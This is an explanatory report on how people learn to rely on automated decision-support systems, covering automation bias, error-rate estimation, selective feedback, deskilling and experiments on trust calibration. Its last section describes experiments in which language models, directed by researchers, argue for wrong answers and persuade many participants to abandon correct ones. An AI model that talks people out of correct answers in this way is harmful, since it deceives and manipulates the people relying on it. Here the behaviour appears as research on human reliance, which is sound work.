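# Human-machine teams: what people learn about automated systems and what they learn from them

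## What people can learn from and about a machine

A human-machine team consists of one or more people and an automated system that share a task and depend on each other's output. Radiologists who read scans with detection software work in such teams, as do pilots who fly with an autopilot. Often the machine is a decision-support system, which is software that makes recommendations a person can accept or reject. Armed forces, for instance, use such systems to tell friendly units from hostile ones. The person keeps the final say largely because the machine makes mistakes that somebody has to catch. Knowing whether people catch these mistakes does not settle whether working with a machine makes them better or worse at the job itself.

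In one kind of aircraft-identification task, participants decide whether an aircraft in an image is friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They have ten seconds, sometimes only seven, and in some images one of the features is hidden. After they answer, the software displays a recommendation, and they either confirm their first answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task of this kind with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used one with cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy.

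After a few hundred aircraft, the analyst may have learned, for example, that the machine's recommendations are good on clear images and poor when the tail is hidden, so she follows it on the clear ones and checks it on the others. This is calibrated reliance, which means following the machine where it is likely to be right and overruling it where it is likely to be wrong.

She may also have learned from the machine by noticing which aircraft it labels hostile and working out what they have in common. This counts as skill transfer if she then identifies aircraft better with the software switched off and the improvement lasts.

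Or she may have learned to coordinate with the machine: when to look at its display, which images to leave to it, and how to divide ten seconds between looking and comparing. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) treats coordination as central to teaming, along with mutual adaptation and shared mental models, meaning that the partners have matching pictures of the task and of each other. Much of this remains an ambition. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, described a US military that wanted machines as partners but at the time mostly had machines that served as tools.

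### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is an attitude. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define it as a person's expectation that a machine will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether she follows the machine's output or overrules it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An analyst may trust the software but have no time to consult it, or distrust it but follow it because smoke hides the aircraft and she has no other information. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of decisions.

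Trust can also be wrong in ways other than being too high or too low. Lee and See add resolution, the degree to which trust changes when the machine's capability changes, and specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions. An analyst who trusts a system with 70 per cent accuracy about as much as one with 95 per cent has poor resolution. If she trusts the software as a whole, even though it reads wing tips well and tails badly, her trust lacks specificity.

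Automation bias means following wrong machine advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from one of the groups that developed the concept, calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. The analyst commits a commission error when the software labels a friendly aircraft hostile and she changes her correct answer to match, although the plainly visible tail does not fit that label. She would commit an omission error if the software instead scanned a stream of images, flagging those worth examining, and she missed a hostile aircraft because it was not flagged. Algorithm aversion, the opposite failing, means rejecting machine advice that is right or better than one's own judgement.

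The term "automation bias" is ambiguous. Horowitz and Kahn define it as relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, but Kahn and colleagues score the aircraft task by counting switches to a wrong recommendation from the AI. They count these switches only in the easier rounds, where a person could check the answer by eye, and leave out the harder ones, where a hidden feature made that impossible. This restriction matters because an analyst who cannot check a system that is right nine times in ten does well to follow it every time, even though she will be wrong one time in ten. Counting errors shows how often reliance leads to mistakes, but not whether the person should have known better.

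### One hundred aircraft

In an invented example of how the two errors add up, the machine is right on 90 of 100 aircraft. The analyst follows 85 of the 90 right recommendations and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, overruling the machine always corrects a wrong recommendation or turns a right one into a mistake.

| | Analyst follows | Analyst overrules |
|---|---|---|
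| Machine right (90) | 85 correct | 5 wrong (algorithm aversion) |
| Machine wrong (10) | 6 wrong (automation bias) | 4 correct |

The team scores 85 + 4 = 89, one less than the machine would have scored alone.

Whether automation bias or algorithm aversion did more damage depends on the comparison. Against a perfect score, the team got eleven aircraft wrong, six through automation bias and five through algorithm aversion, so automation bias looks like the bigger problem. When the team is compared with the machine alone, those six make no difference, because the machine would have got them wrong too. The team got one more aircraft wrong than the machine would have, because the analyst rejected five good recommendations and caught only four mistakes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual definition of appropriate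 reliance has this problem, because a team that does worse than its machine seems to rely on it too little even when most of the team's mistakes come from accepting bad advice.

In a choice between two options, the team's score is the machine's score, plus the wrong recommendations the analyst overrules, minus the right ones she overrules. Here that is 90 + 4 − 5 = 89. She improves on the machine only if more than half of her overrulings are correct, and only four of her nine were. She still did much better than chance. She overruled 40 per cent of the wrong recommendations and under 6 per cent of the right ones, while nine random overrulings would have caught about one mistake and left the team near 83. But right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even a low rate of needless overruling can cancel out what she gains by catching errors. If the machine were right 99 times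 in 100 and she overruled at the same two rates, the team would score about 94.

The table leaves out what the person thought before she saw the recommendation. If her first answer already agreed with the machine's, nobody can tell whether she relied on the machine. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the machine's answer when it differs from her own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise sorts cases by whether the first answer was right, whether the advice was right, and whether the person switched.

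Suppose the analyst had also recorded a first answer for each aircraft without the machine's help, and 76 of these were right. Her first answers matched the machine's on 74 aircraft, 70 of them correctly and 4 wrongly, and she left those answers unchanged. In the 26 disagreements, the machine was right 20 times and she was right 6 times. She switched to the machine's answer in 15 of the 20 and in 2 of the 6. So in four of the six cases counted as automation bias, she had made the same mistake on her own, and in only two did she give up a correct answer because of the machine. With 15 errors corrected and two introduced, her total rose from 76 to 89.

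The analyst's losses here have two parts, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss and discrimination loss. If the screen held enough information to settle all 26 disagreements, which is a generous assumption, a perfect chooser would score 96, missing only the four cases that both the analyst and the machine got wrong. That chooser would overrule the machine six times, whereas the analyst overruled it nine times. At best, nine overrulings would correct all six errors and introduce three new ones, for a score of 93. So three of her seven lost points come from overruling too often (reliance loss), and the other four come from overruling the wrong recommendations (discrimination loss). Telling her how accurate the machine is might correct the first problem, but it would do little for the second, which requires knowing where the machine fails or being better at recognizing aircraft.

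### Why one kind of learning need not bring another

An analyst can learn to follow the software unless an aircraft's tail is hidden, without learning anything about tails. Her reliance on the software improves, but she is no better than before at identifying aircraft without it. In principle, her unaided performance can also improve while her reliance gets worse. If she adopts the machine's way of telling aircraft apart, she may also start making its mistakes. She then disagrees with it less often when it is wrong, which makes her a worse check on it. Coordination can improve without any change in her reliance or unaided performance. For example, she may get through more images an hour because she knows the display, while judging each one only as accurately as she did in her first week.

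*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework that separates what a person produces with the machine from the state in which she arrives at the next task. The framework treats competence, reliance and the ability to judge one's own performance as parts of that state that can change in different directions, so a high team score does not determine any of them.

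The aims can even conflict. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) distinguishes a display that helps a person make the current decision with the machine from one that improves her later judgement without it. Noti and Donahue (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model this conflict with an algorithm that selects the features a person may consider. The algorithm can show her features she already knows how to use, which leads to a better decision today, or more informative features that she still misjudges, which leads to worse decisions until she learns how much weight to give them.

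If the software fails one morning and the analyst's score falls from 89 to 76, the 13-point drop measures the software's contribution. It is not evidence of deskilling, which is a fall in unaided performance after a period of machine assistance. Detecting deskilling requires her unaided score from before that period, and preferably the scores of similar analysts who worked without the software over the same months, because people also change with practice and time. Suppose her unaided score was 76 both before and after, while the analysts without the software rose from 76 to 82. She has lost no skill, but the assistance may have kept her from improving by six points, which a before-and-after comparison of her scores alone would miss.

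### Knowledge, speed and precision

What people can learn from a machine depends on why it performs well. Part of its advantage may be knowledge of which option is better, such as that a certain wing with a certain tail means a hostile aircraft. Part may be speed, if it classifies an image in a fraction of a second while the analyst needs most of her ten seconds. Precision may account for the rest, since software can measure the taper of a wing more finely than the eye can. An experiment could separate these in the analyst's case. Giving her unlimited time would show how much of the gap is due to speed, and then printing the measured angle beside the image would show how much is due to precision. The remaining gap would be mostly due to knowledge.

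In other tasks, machines owe their advantage to a different mix of strengths. CSET names the board game Go and simulated aerial combat among the fields in which machines have beaten expert humans. A superhuman system, one that outperforms the best people at a defined task, wins at Go by choosing better moves rather than by placing stones faster or more precisely. But it may find those moves by examining far more positions than a person could, so a player might adopt a move without being able to repeat the calculation behind it. In a dogfight, reaction time and aim count directly, so a pilot could understand a program's tactics perfectly but lack the physical skill to fly them.

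People may be able to acquire some of a machine's knowledge, because they teach one another strategies and concepts all the time, but some of what a machine has learned may not exist in a form that anyone can state or teach. Practice also makes people faster and more exact, up to a limit that a machine may not share. How much people can improve in knowledge, speed and precision is an empirical question.

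### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical models establish limits on what a person could learn from a given amount of feedback under stated assumptions, but they don't show how close real people come to those limits. Laboratory experiments can identify causes because they randomly assign people to different kinds of assistance, and the experimenter knows the right answer to every case. Their weakness is the participants and the setting. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who have little skill to lose and little experience to help them challenge a machine.

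Game records contain very large numbers of expert decisions, made before and after strong programs appeared, and a program can grade every move. But nobody assigned the players to study with a machine, and other things changed in the same years. Teaching experiments measure skill transfer most directly, provided learners take the final test without the machine and on new problems. A test on the same afternoon provides little evidence of whether the skill lasts.

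Studies of skilled workers involve real stakes and months or years of use, but it is hard to isolate the effect of new software in them because hospitals and firms seldom hold everything else constant while introducing it. Military exercises come closer to the conditions of use than laboratory experiments do, but they usually have few participants. Accident reports reconstruct a single failure in detail, sometimes minute by minute, and can reveal a chain of errors that no experimenter would have thought to stage. They cannot show how often relying on a system leads to failure, because nobody writes a report when a crew relies on the same system in the same way and it is right.

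## Theory: how much repeated use can teach about a machine's errors

An analyst who checks 30 of the aircraft software's recommendations and finds them all correct has only a limited sample from which to estimate its error rate. If the software errs in a fraction p of cases, independently each time, the chance of 30 correct recommendations in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. Her result would be surprising at an error rate of 10 per cent, where that chance is about 4 per cent, but unremarkable at 5 per cent, where it is 21 per cent.

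The rule of three gives a quick estimate of the highest error rate that remains plausible after n checked cases without an error. At 95 per cent confidence, that rate is about 3/n. The figure comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5 per cent and solving for p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Thirty clean cases therefore exclude only error rates above about 10 per cent, and 300 exclude only those above about 1 per cent. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no harm does not show a drug to be harmless, and advises researchers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. An analyst should likewise ask how thoroughly she checked each recommendation, since a wrong one that she glanced at and let through will look to her like a clean case.

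Practice sessions are usually too short to reveal rare faults. If a fault occurs in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of not seeing it in 50 practice trials is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent. It would take about 300 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Calibrated reliance requires even more evidence, because she has to know where the software errs as well as how often. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a particular age or sex. If one image in ten has a hidden tail, 300 checks without an error include only about 30 such images, and an error rate of up to 10 per cent on hidden tails remains plausible. She also needs to see several errors to find a pattern in them. Collecting ten errors takes about 100 cases when the software is 90 per cent accurate, and about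 1,000 when it is 99 per cent accurate.

People seldom start from nothing, since a manual or an instructor usually tells them how good the machine is. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, combines such a statement with experience in one formula:

perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + recommendations seen to be right) ÷ (κ + recommendations seen)

Here κ is the weight the person gives the statement, measured in cases. If the analyst has heard that the software is 90 per cent accurate and gives this the weight of 20 cases, 30 checks that find no errors raise her estimate to (18 + 30)/50, or 96 per cent. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses a formula of the same form as a benchmark for real people. Their reported beliefs did not change after 67.3 per cent of the outcomes they saw, though some beliefs may have shifted by too little to report.

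### Outcomes that arrive late, or only for some cases

These calculations assume that the analyst finds out whether the software was right. In a simulator she can find out at once, but on operations it may take days or never happen. If she judges 100 aircraft a day and the answers arrive ten days later, she will have used the software about a thousand times before she learns whether its first judgment was right. If the answers never arrive, she can still notice how often the software's judgments match hers, but a match is weak evidence of accuracy when both may be making the same mistake. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* reports a 2026 experiment without explicit feedback in which participants as a group showed no learning over time.

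Often the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of an employer, who observes a candidate's job performance only after hiring that candidate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a judge can learn whether a defendant reoffends only if the defendant is released before trial. An employer who follows a hiring program will therefore see when it recommends a poor candidate but never when it rejects a good one, however many years they use it.

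*Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, models mathematically how this selective feedback changes a person's opinion of a machine. In their example, a doctor decides whether to perform biopsies, and a machine advises her. The machine is either better or worse than she is, but she doesn't know which. She verifies its advice, and revises her opinion of it, only when she performs the biopsy.

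An invented example shows how this can mislead her. Of 1,000 patients, 100 need a biopsy. The better machine recommends one for 90 of these and, wrongly, for 90 of the other 900. The worse machine would recommend one for 70 of the 100 and, wrongly, for 270 of the 900. Suppose the doctor has the better machine and follows it. Each correct recommendation multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 9/7, and each false alarm divides them by three. With 90 of each, the false alarms outweigh the correct recommendations, and she concludes that she has the worse machine. The 820 patients for whom it advised against a biopsy ought to change her mind, because the worse machine would have advised against only 660. But she verified none of those cases, so in the model they don't affect her belief.

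Once she loses confidence in the machine, she returns to her own judgement and biopsies the patients she thinks need it. The machine had advised against some of these biopsies, so the results now test its negative advice too, and over time they show that it is better than she is. Her confidence recovers, she starts following the machine again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that when the machine is better than she is and cases needing action are rare enough, her belief about it never settles.

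When cases needing action are common, the doctor may end up permanently trusting a worse machine. If 700 of the 1,000 patients need a biopsy, the worse machine correctly recommends 490 and raises only 90 false alarms. A doctor who follows it sees mostly successes and never learns about the 210 patients it missed. She may still reach the right conclusion, but in the model there is a positive probability that she never does.

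In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), De Véricourt takes the result to mean that mistrust may not be the only reason people keep overruling good machines. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the doctor ignores every case she did not verify. A hospital could weaken that assumption by following up a random sample of the patients who had no biopsy.

### When the machine or its surroundings change

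Past experience with a machine is evidence about how it performs today only if little has changed since. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who has learned over a year that she can trust a system's advice on elderly patients. If an update makes the system more accurate overall but introduces errors on elderly patients, she will act on wrong advice that her experience gave her no reason to doubt. The team can then perform worse than it did before the update, despite the system's higher overall accuracy.

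The surroundings can change too. An opponent may field a new type of aircraft, or learn which features the software relies on and disguise them. After each change, the analyst must either keep old cases that may no longer apply or start again with a small sample. If the supplier updates the software monthly and she checks 100 aircraft a month, a month without errors rules out only error rates above about 3 per cent before the next update restarts the count.

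### Bainbridge's ironies

Reliable machines also take away the practice people need to cope when the machines fail. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered industrial process plants and aircraft flight decks, where automatic systems did the routine control and a human operator monitored them and took over when something went wrong. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, including the rare and difficult ones.

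Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like a beginner. She also needs more skill than usual, because something is already wrong with the plant when she takes over. She must work out whether the swings come from that fault or from her own clumsy corrections.

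Knowledge of the process fades in the same way. People most easily recall what they use often, and Bainbridge argued that working knowledge of a plant develops only through using it and seeing the results. An operator taking over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but in an emergency there is no time for that.

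Monitoring an automated system is hard. Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even highly motivated people cannot pay full attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. But no one can simulate a fault no one has thought of, so she argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

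Her paper was mainly an argument supported by a handful of studies. Data on whether skilled workers lose their skills came later. She reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had acquired as manual operators, which their successors would not have. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) models the same mechanism for office work, with people learning to judge work by doing it. The model predicts that if juniors do less, the shortage of competent reviewers will appear only when those juniors reach senior posts. Gan describes this prediction as untested.

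In Trattner's model, people check the evidence less as they come to see an assistant as more reliable, and they lose practice because they learn to judge for themselves mainly through those checks. Someone who believes that an assistant sometimes errs should therefore retain more skill than someone who believes it never does, even if neither has seen it make a mistake. So far Trattner has only simulated this effect.

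### The time it takes to check

Speed makes the monitor's task harder still. Bainbridge pointed out that when engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. Nobody can therefore check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear what standard the operator should use. Designers could slow the computer down and have it use methods the operator can follow, but that would lose some of the efficiency the plant wanted from it.

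Even when a person is fully able to check a recommendation, doing so takes time. If the analyst needs ten seconds per image, she can check 360 an hour. At 720 recommendations an hour she checks half of them, and at 1,440 a quarter. Gan's formula for the share of outputs that people and software can check between them is

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)

with a maximum of one. Here m is the share that software can check mechanically, V is the human time available, κ is the time one check takes (not the κ in Trattner's formula), and G is the number of outputs. With m at 0.2 and enough people for half the remaining work, the share is 60 per cent. If output doubles, it falls to 40 per cent. More mechanical checking helps, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that a machine which shares the failure modes of the one it checks will miss the same errors and give false confidence.

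When recommendations arrive faster than the analyst can check them, she can let them queue, accept some unchecked, or spend less time on each. If the task has a deadline, a queue defeats the purpose of a fast machine. Software teams already face this problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that a system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, and review capacity does not grow with that number. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which concerns policing, observes that proper oversight takes up the time the technology was supposed to free.

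Better accuracy does not necessarily solve this. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI-assisted development triples the applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half, because the agency handles three times as many cases at half the error rate. Errors also make up a smaller share of the cases, and human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets.

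A shortage of checking time also slows learning, because n in the rule of three is the number of checked cases. An analyst who checks one recommendation in ten needs 3,000 recommendations to accumulate 300 checks. Checking the suspicious ones catches more errors, but only a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often the software is wrong. An organization can learn faster than any one person in it by pooling records. Ten analysts who each check 30 random cases have 300 between them, and they can do some of the checking after the shift, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

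### What later evidence can test

If these arguments are right, people should learn when to rely on a machine if outcomes come quickly and errors are common, and learn little if errors are rare or outcomes stay hidden. After the machine is updated, their experience with the old version should mislead them for a while. Operators who only monitor should lose skill at the tasks they have stopped doing. When a machine produces recommendations faster, each one should get less checking unless someone adds staff or automates the checks. Rapid learning from a handful of rare errors would count against the theory, at least in its simple form.

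There is good reason to expect such learning in some settings, because people do not have to treat every recommendation as equally likely to be wrong. Suppose the aircraft software also displays its confidence, and that its confidence is low on 20 images out of 100. If eight of its ten errors fall among those 20, it is wrong 40 per cent of the time when its confidence is low and 2.5 per cent of the time otherwise. The analyst could notice this difference within a hundred cases and use it to decide which images to check, which she could not do from the overall error rate of 10 per cent alone. Knowledge of the task can help her even sooner. If she knows that the tail distinguishes two types of aircraft, she has reason to doubt the software when the tail is hidden, before she has seen it make a mistake.

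Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn to use such a signal quickly. Their 200 participants had to predict whether an AI's answer was right from its stated confidence alone. Over 50 trials, those who saw an overconfident AI improved from 55 to 87 per cent correct, so they had learned to discount its confidence. But the conditions were close to ideal for learning, because the AI was wrong half the time and participants found out immediately after every answer whether it was right. A system that is wrong once in a hundred cases gives people far fewer errors from which to learn how far to trust its confidence. The errors it makes with high confidence are the most dangerous, and the rule of three applies to them again. After 300 high-confidence answers without an error, an error rate of up to 1 per cent among such answers is still plausible.

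## Laboratory experiments: whether people learn when to rely on a machine

In an experiment by Li and Steyvers, 200 people each watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous, along with its stated confidence, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Every colour actually had the same number of dots, so looking harder at the animation didn't help, and people could do well only by learning about the AI. This makes the experiment an unusually pure test of learning when to rely on a machine.

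Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant an AI with one of four patterns of confidence. The standard AI was usually right when its confidence was above 50 per cent and usually wrong when it was below. The overconfident AI gave higher numbers throughout, so it was best to believe it only when its confidence was above 75 per cent. For the underconfident AI, the best threshold was 25 per cent. The reversed AI was usually right when its confidence was low. All four were right half the time, so a participant who always believed the AI would score 50 per cent.

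| AI's confidence | Best policy | Correct, trials 1–10 | Correct, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Believe it above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Believe it above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Believe it above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Believe it below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People who had the overconfident AI learned when to rely on it (calibrated reliance) in about nine minutes. They accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19 per cent in the last ten. In those last ten trials they also accepted 92 per cent of its right answers, so they had not simply become suspicious of it.

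The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classed participants as non-learners if they got no more than 60 per cent of the last 20 trials right. Non-learners made up 44 per cent of the participants with the reversed AI and less than 15 per cent with each of the others. The reversed signal contained as much information as the standard one, since a person only had to do the opposite of what it suggested. But people arrived expecting confidence to go with accuracy, and many found it easier to adjust how much they believed a confident machine than to give up that expectation.

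The AI's confidence in this task separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97 per cent. Even a perfect learner gains less from a system whose confidence is often high when it is wrong and low when it is right.

### How one error changes a belief

Li and Steyvers describe a participant's belief about the AI with an equation:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

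The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero at 50 per cent, about 2.2 at 90 per cent and about −2.2 at 10 per cent. Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is her sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w trusts the AI less when it states more confidence.

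After each trial the person compares what happened with what she expected. Her prediction error is 1 minus the perceived accuracy if the AI was right, and 0 minus the perceived accuracy if it was wrong. She then adjusts both numbers:

new b = b + learning rate × prediction error

new w = w + learning rate × prediction error × log-odds of stated confidence

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first developed to explain conditioning.

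The average participant started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. When the AI stated 90 per cent confidence, the log-odds of perceived accuracy were 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is an expected accuracy of 89 per cent. If the AI is then wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both numbers, b falls to 0.44 and w to 0.34, and the participant expects the AI to be right only 76 per cent of the time when it next states 90 per cent confidence. If the AI is right instead, the prediction error is only 0.11, and the expectation rises from 89 to 90 per cent. After one wrong answer, it takes about six right answers at the same stated confidence to bring their expectation back to 89 per cent.

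That wrong answer also changes how she reads the rest of the scale. Before it, she expected an answer given with 10 per cent confidence to be right 29 per cent of the time. Afterwards she expects 43 per cent, because her lower w means she gives less weight to the AI's confidence, whether it is high or low.

Real participants' learning rates varied with the AI's bias and with whether its answer was right. With the overconfident AI, they changed their baseline trust at a rate of 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. With the underconfident AI, the rates were 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. In both cases they learned most from the outcomes that revealed the bias. With the reversed AI, people who learned the pattern changed w at a rate of 0.50 after a wrong answer, compared with 0.015 for non-learners. The non-learners finished with a w of about zero, which means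 they largely ignored the AI's confidence. The model matched 75 per cent of individual decisions, so it describes the general course of learning better than any single choice.

### When the machine's reliability changes

Each AI in the dot experiment kept the same pattern for all 50 trials. Earlier experiments tested what happens when a machine gets better or worse without warning. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked people to classify vessels on a maritime display with the help of automation. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 240 students in three such experiments.

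The students had rules for sorting vessels into six types. They classified each vessel themselves, stated their confidence, saw the software's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. Then they learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the software's next classification would be correct. In one experiment, the software was right 90 or 60 per cent of the time for the first 40 vessels and 75 per cent after that. In another, some students had software whose accuracy switched between 95 and 55 per cent every 40 vessels. In the third, the researchers told students at the start that the software had been 90 per cent accurate in the past. Its accuracy stayed at 90 per cent for the first 40 vessels, dropped to 70, 50 or 30 per cent for the next 40, and then returned to 90.

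On average, the students' estimates moved towards the software's true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The software's latest performance had a large effect on the estimates.

Giving extra weight to recent cases makes sense when a machine may have changed. By the end of the drop, a student in the group with the drop to 30 per cent would have seen 48 correct recommendations out of 80. If she had weighted all cases equally, she would have estimated the machine's accuracy at 60 per cent, twice the true figure. Counting only the last ten cases would have given her an estimate of 30 per cent. But her estimate would also fluctuate when nothing had changed, because ten cases often contain an unusual number of errors by chance. People may avoid this problem by using a slow-moving estimate by default and switching to a fast-moving one after a big surprise. Strickland and colleagues cite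 earlier research on how people learn probabilities, in which a two-speed rule like this fitted people's estimates better than a single-speed rule.

People's prior beliefs about automation can persist through a fair amount of experience. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people trusted more reliable automation more after 40 trials. But their general inclination to trust automation, which was unrelated to the system's reliability, still predicted their trust as well.

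A software update can make a machine more accurate and still make the team worse, because the user's sense of when to trust the machine may no longer be right. Bansal and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 with their hypothetical doctor, whose system changed after she had learned when to trust it. Suppose, as before, that the aircraft software makes ten errors in 100 images, eight of them among the 20 on which its confidence is low. The analyst checks those 20 and corrects the eight errors, for a team score of 98. An update then reduces the errors to six, but only one is among the 20 low-confidence images. If the analyst still checks only the low-confidence images, she corrects one error and misses five. The team's score falls from 98 to 95, even though the software's own score has risen from 90 to 94.

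Tracking the software's overall reliability, as the students did with the vessels, would not have revealed the problem to her, because the software had improved overall. She would have had to keep checking some of the images on which it was confident.

### Advisers that were always right or always wrong

A chatbot can argue for its advice, unlike a recommendation that appears on a screen. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people still learn from an adviser's track record when the adviser can try to persuade them.

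In all four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of these questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. During the first four discussions the adviser built up a good or a bad record. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told which answer to defend. Participants did not know this, although the instructions warned them that the adviser might sometimes be wrong.

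In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates discussed questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which defended the right answer in all, two or none of the first four discussions. Participants learned the right answer after each discussion. The fifth question was one on which they had felt unsure. The adviser with the perfect record persuaded 95 per cent of them to switch answers, the one with the mixed record 80 per cent, and the one that had always been wrong 61 per cent. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. Most people still followed the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row. They had noticed its errors, rating its reliability 2.5 on a seven-point scale, and their trust in it had fallen much further than their reliance on it.

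The second experiment, with 128 undergraduates, was the same except that nobody learned the right answers. This time the three advisers persuaded 90, 88 and 89 per cent.

Because these two experiments took place at different times, the difference might have come from the participants rather than the feedback. The third experiment therefore assigned 420 undergraduates at random to receive feedback or not. It also made the adviser's task harder by using a last question that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent, so anyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Half of the conditions replaced the discussion with a hint, a single message that named an answer but gave no reasons.

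| Participants who switched to the wrong answer | Adviser right 4 times out of 4 | Adviser wrong 4 times out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Discussion, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

People clearly distinguished the good adviser from the bad one when they had feedback, but there is no sign that they did so without it. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be due to chance, so it does not show that they preferred the bad adviser.

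The 67 per cent is evidence of learning, but it is also the worst result in the table. These participants had correctly learned that the adviser had been right every time, and this led two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer. Their choice was reasonable, because the adviser had a perfect record, while 45 per cent of the answers that participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. They had no way of knowing that the researchers would make the adviser argue for a wrong answer on the fifth question. The same thing can happen outside the laboratory when a machine that has been reliable on one kind of case is used on another.

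Hints, which are closer to what most decision-support software provides, were much less persuasive than discussions. People also learned from the hints' track record, and on the researchers' main measure there was no clear evidence that discussion made people give the adviser's record more weight. Discussion seems to have made people more willing to follow the adviser whatever its record.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Of the 386 participants recruited online, 263 made the decisions, and all 263 received feedback. On the last question, the language model succeeded 55 per cent of the time after a mixed record, and a perfect record raised this to 90 per cent. For human advisers the figures were 45 and 51 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over all five questions, participants ended up with the language model's answer 83 per cent of the time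 and the human adviser's 65 per cent.

Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in language models, but the human and machine advisers also differed in other ways. The language model's messages were about four times as long. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often did not know the subject, and they said something false in 35 per cent of the discussions in which they were defending the right answer. Their listeners may have been responding to poor arguments rather than to the adviser being human.

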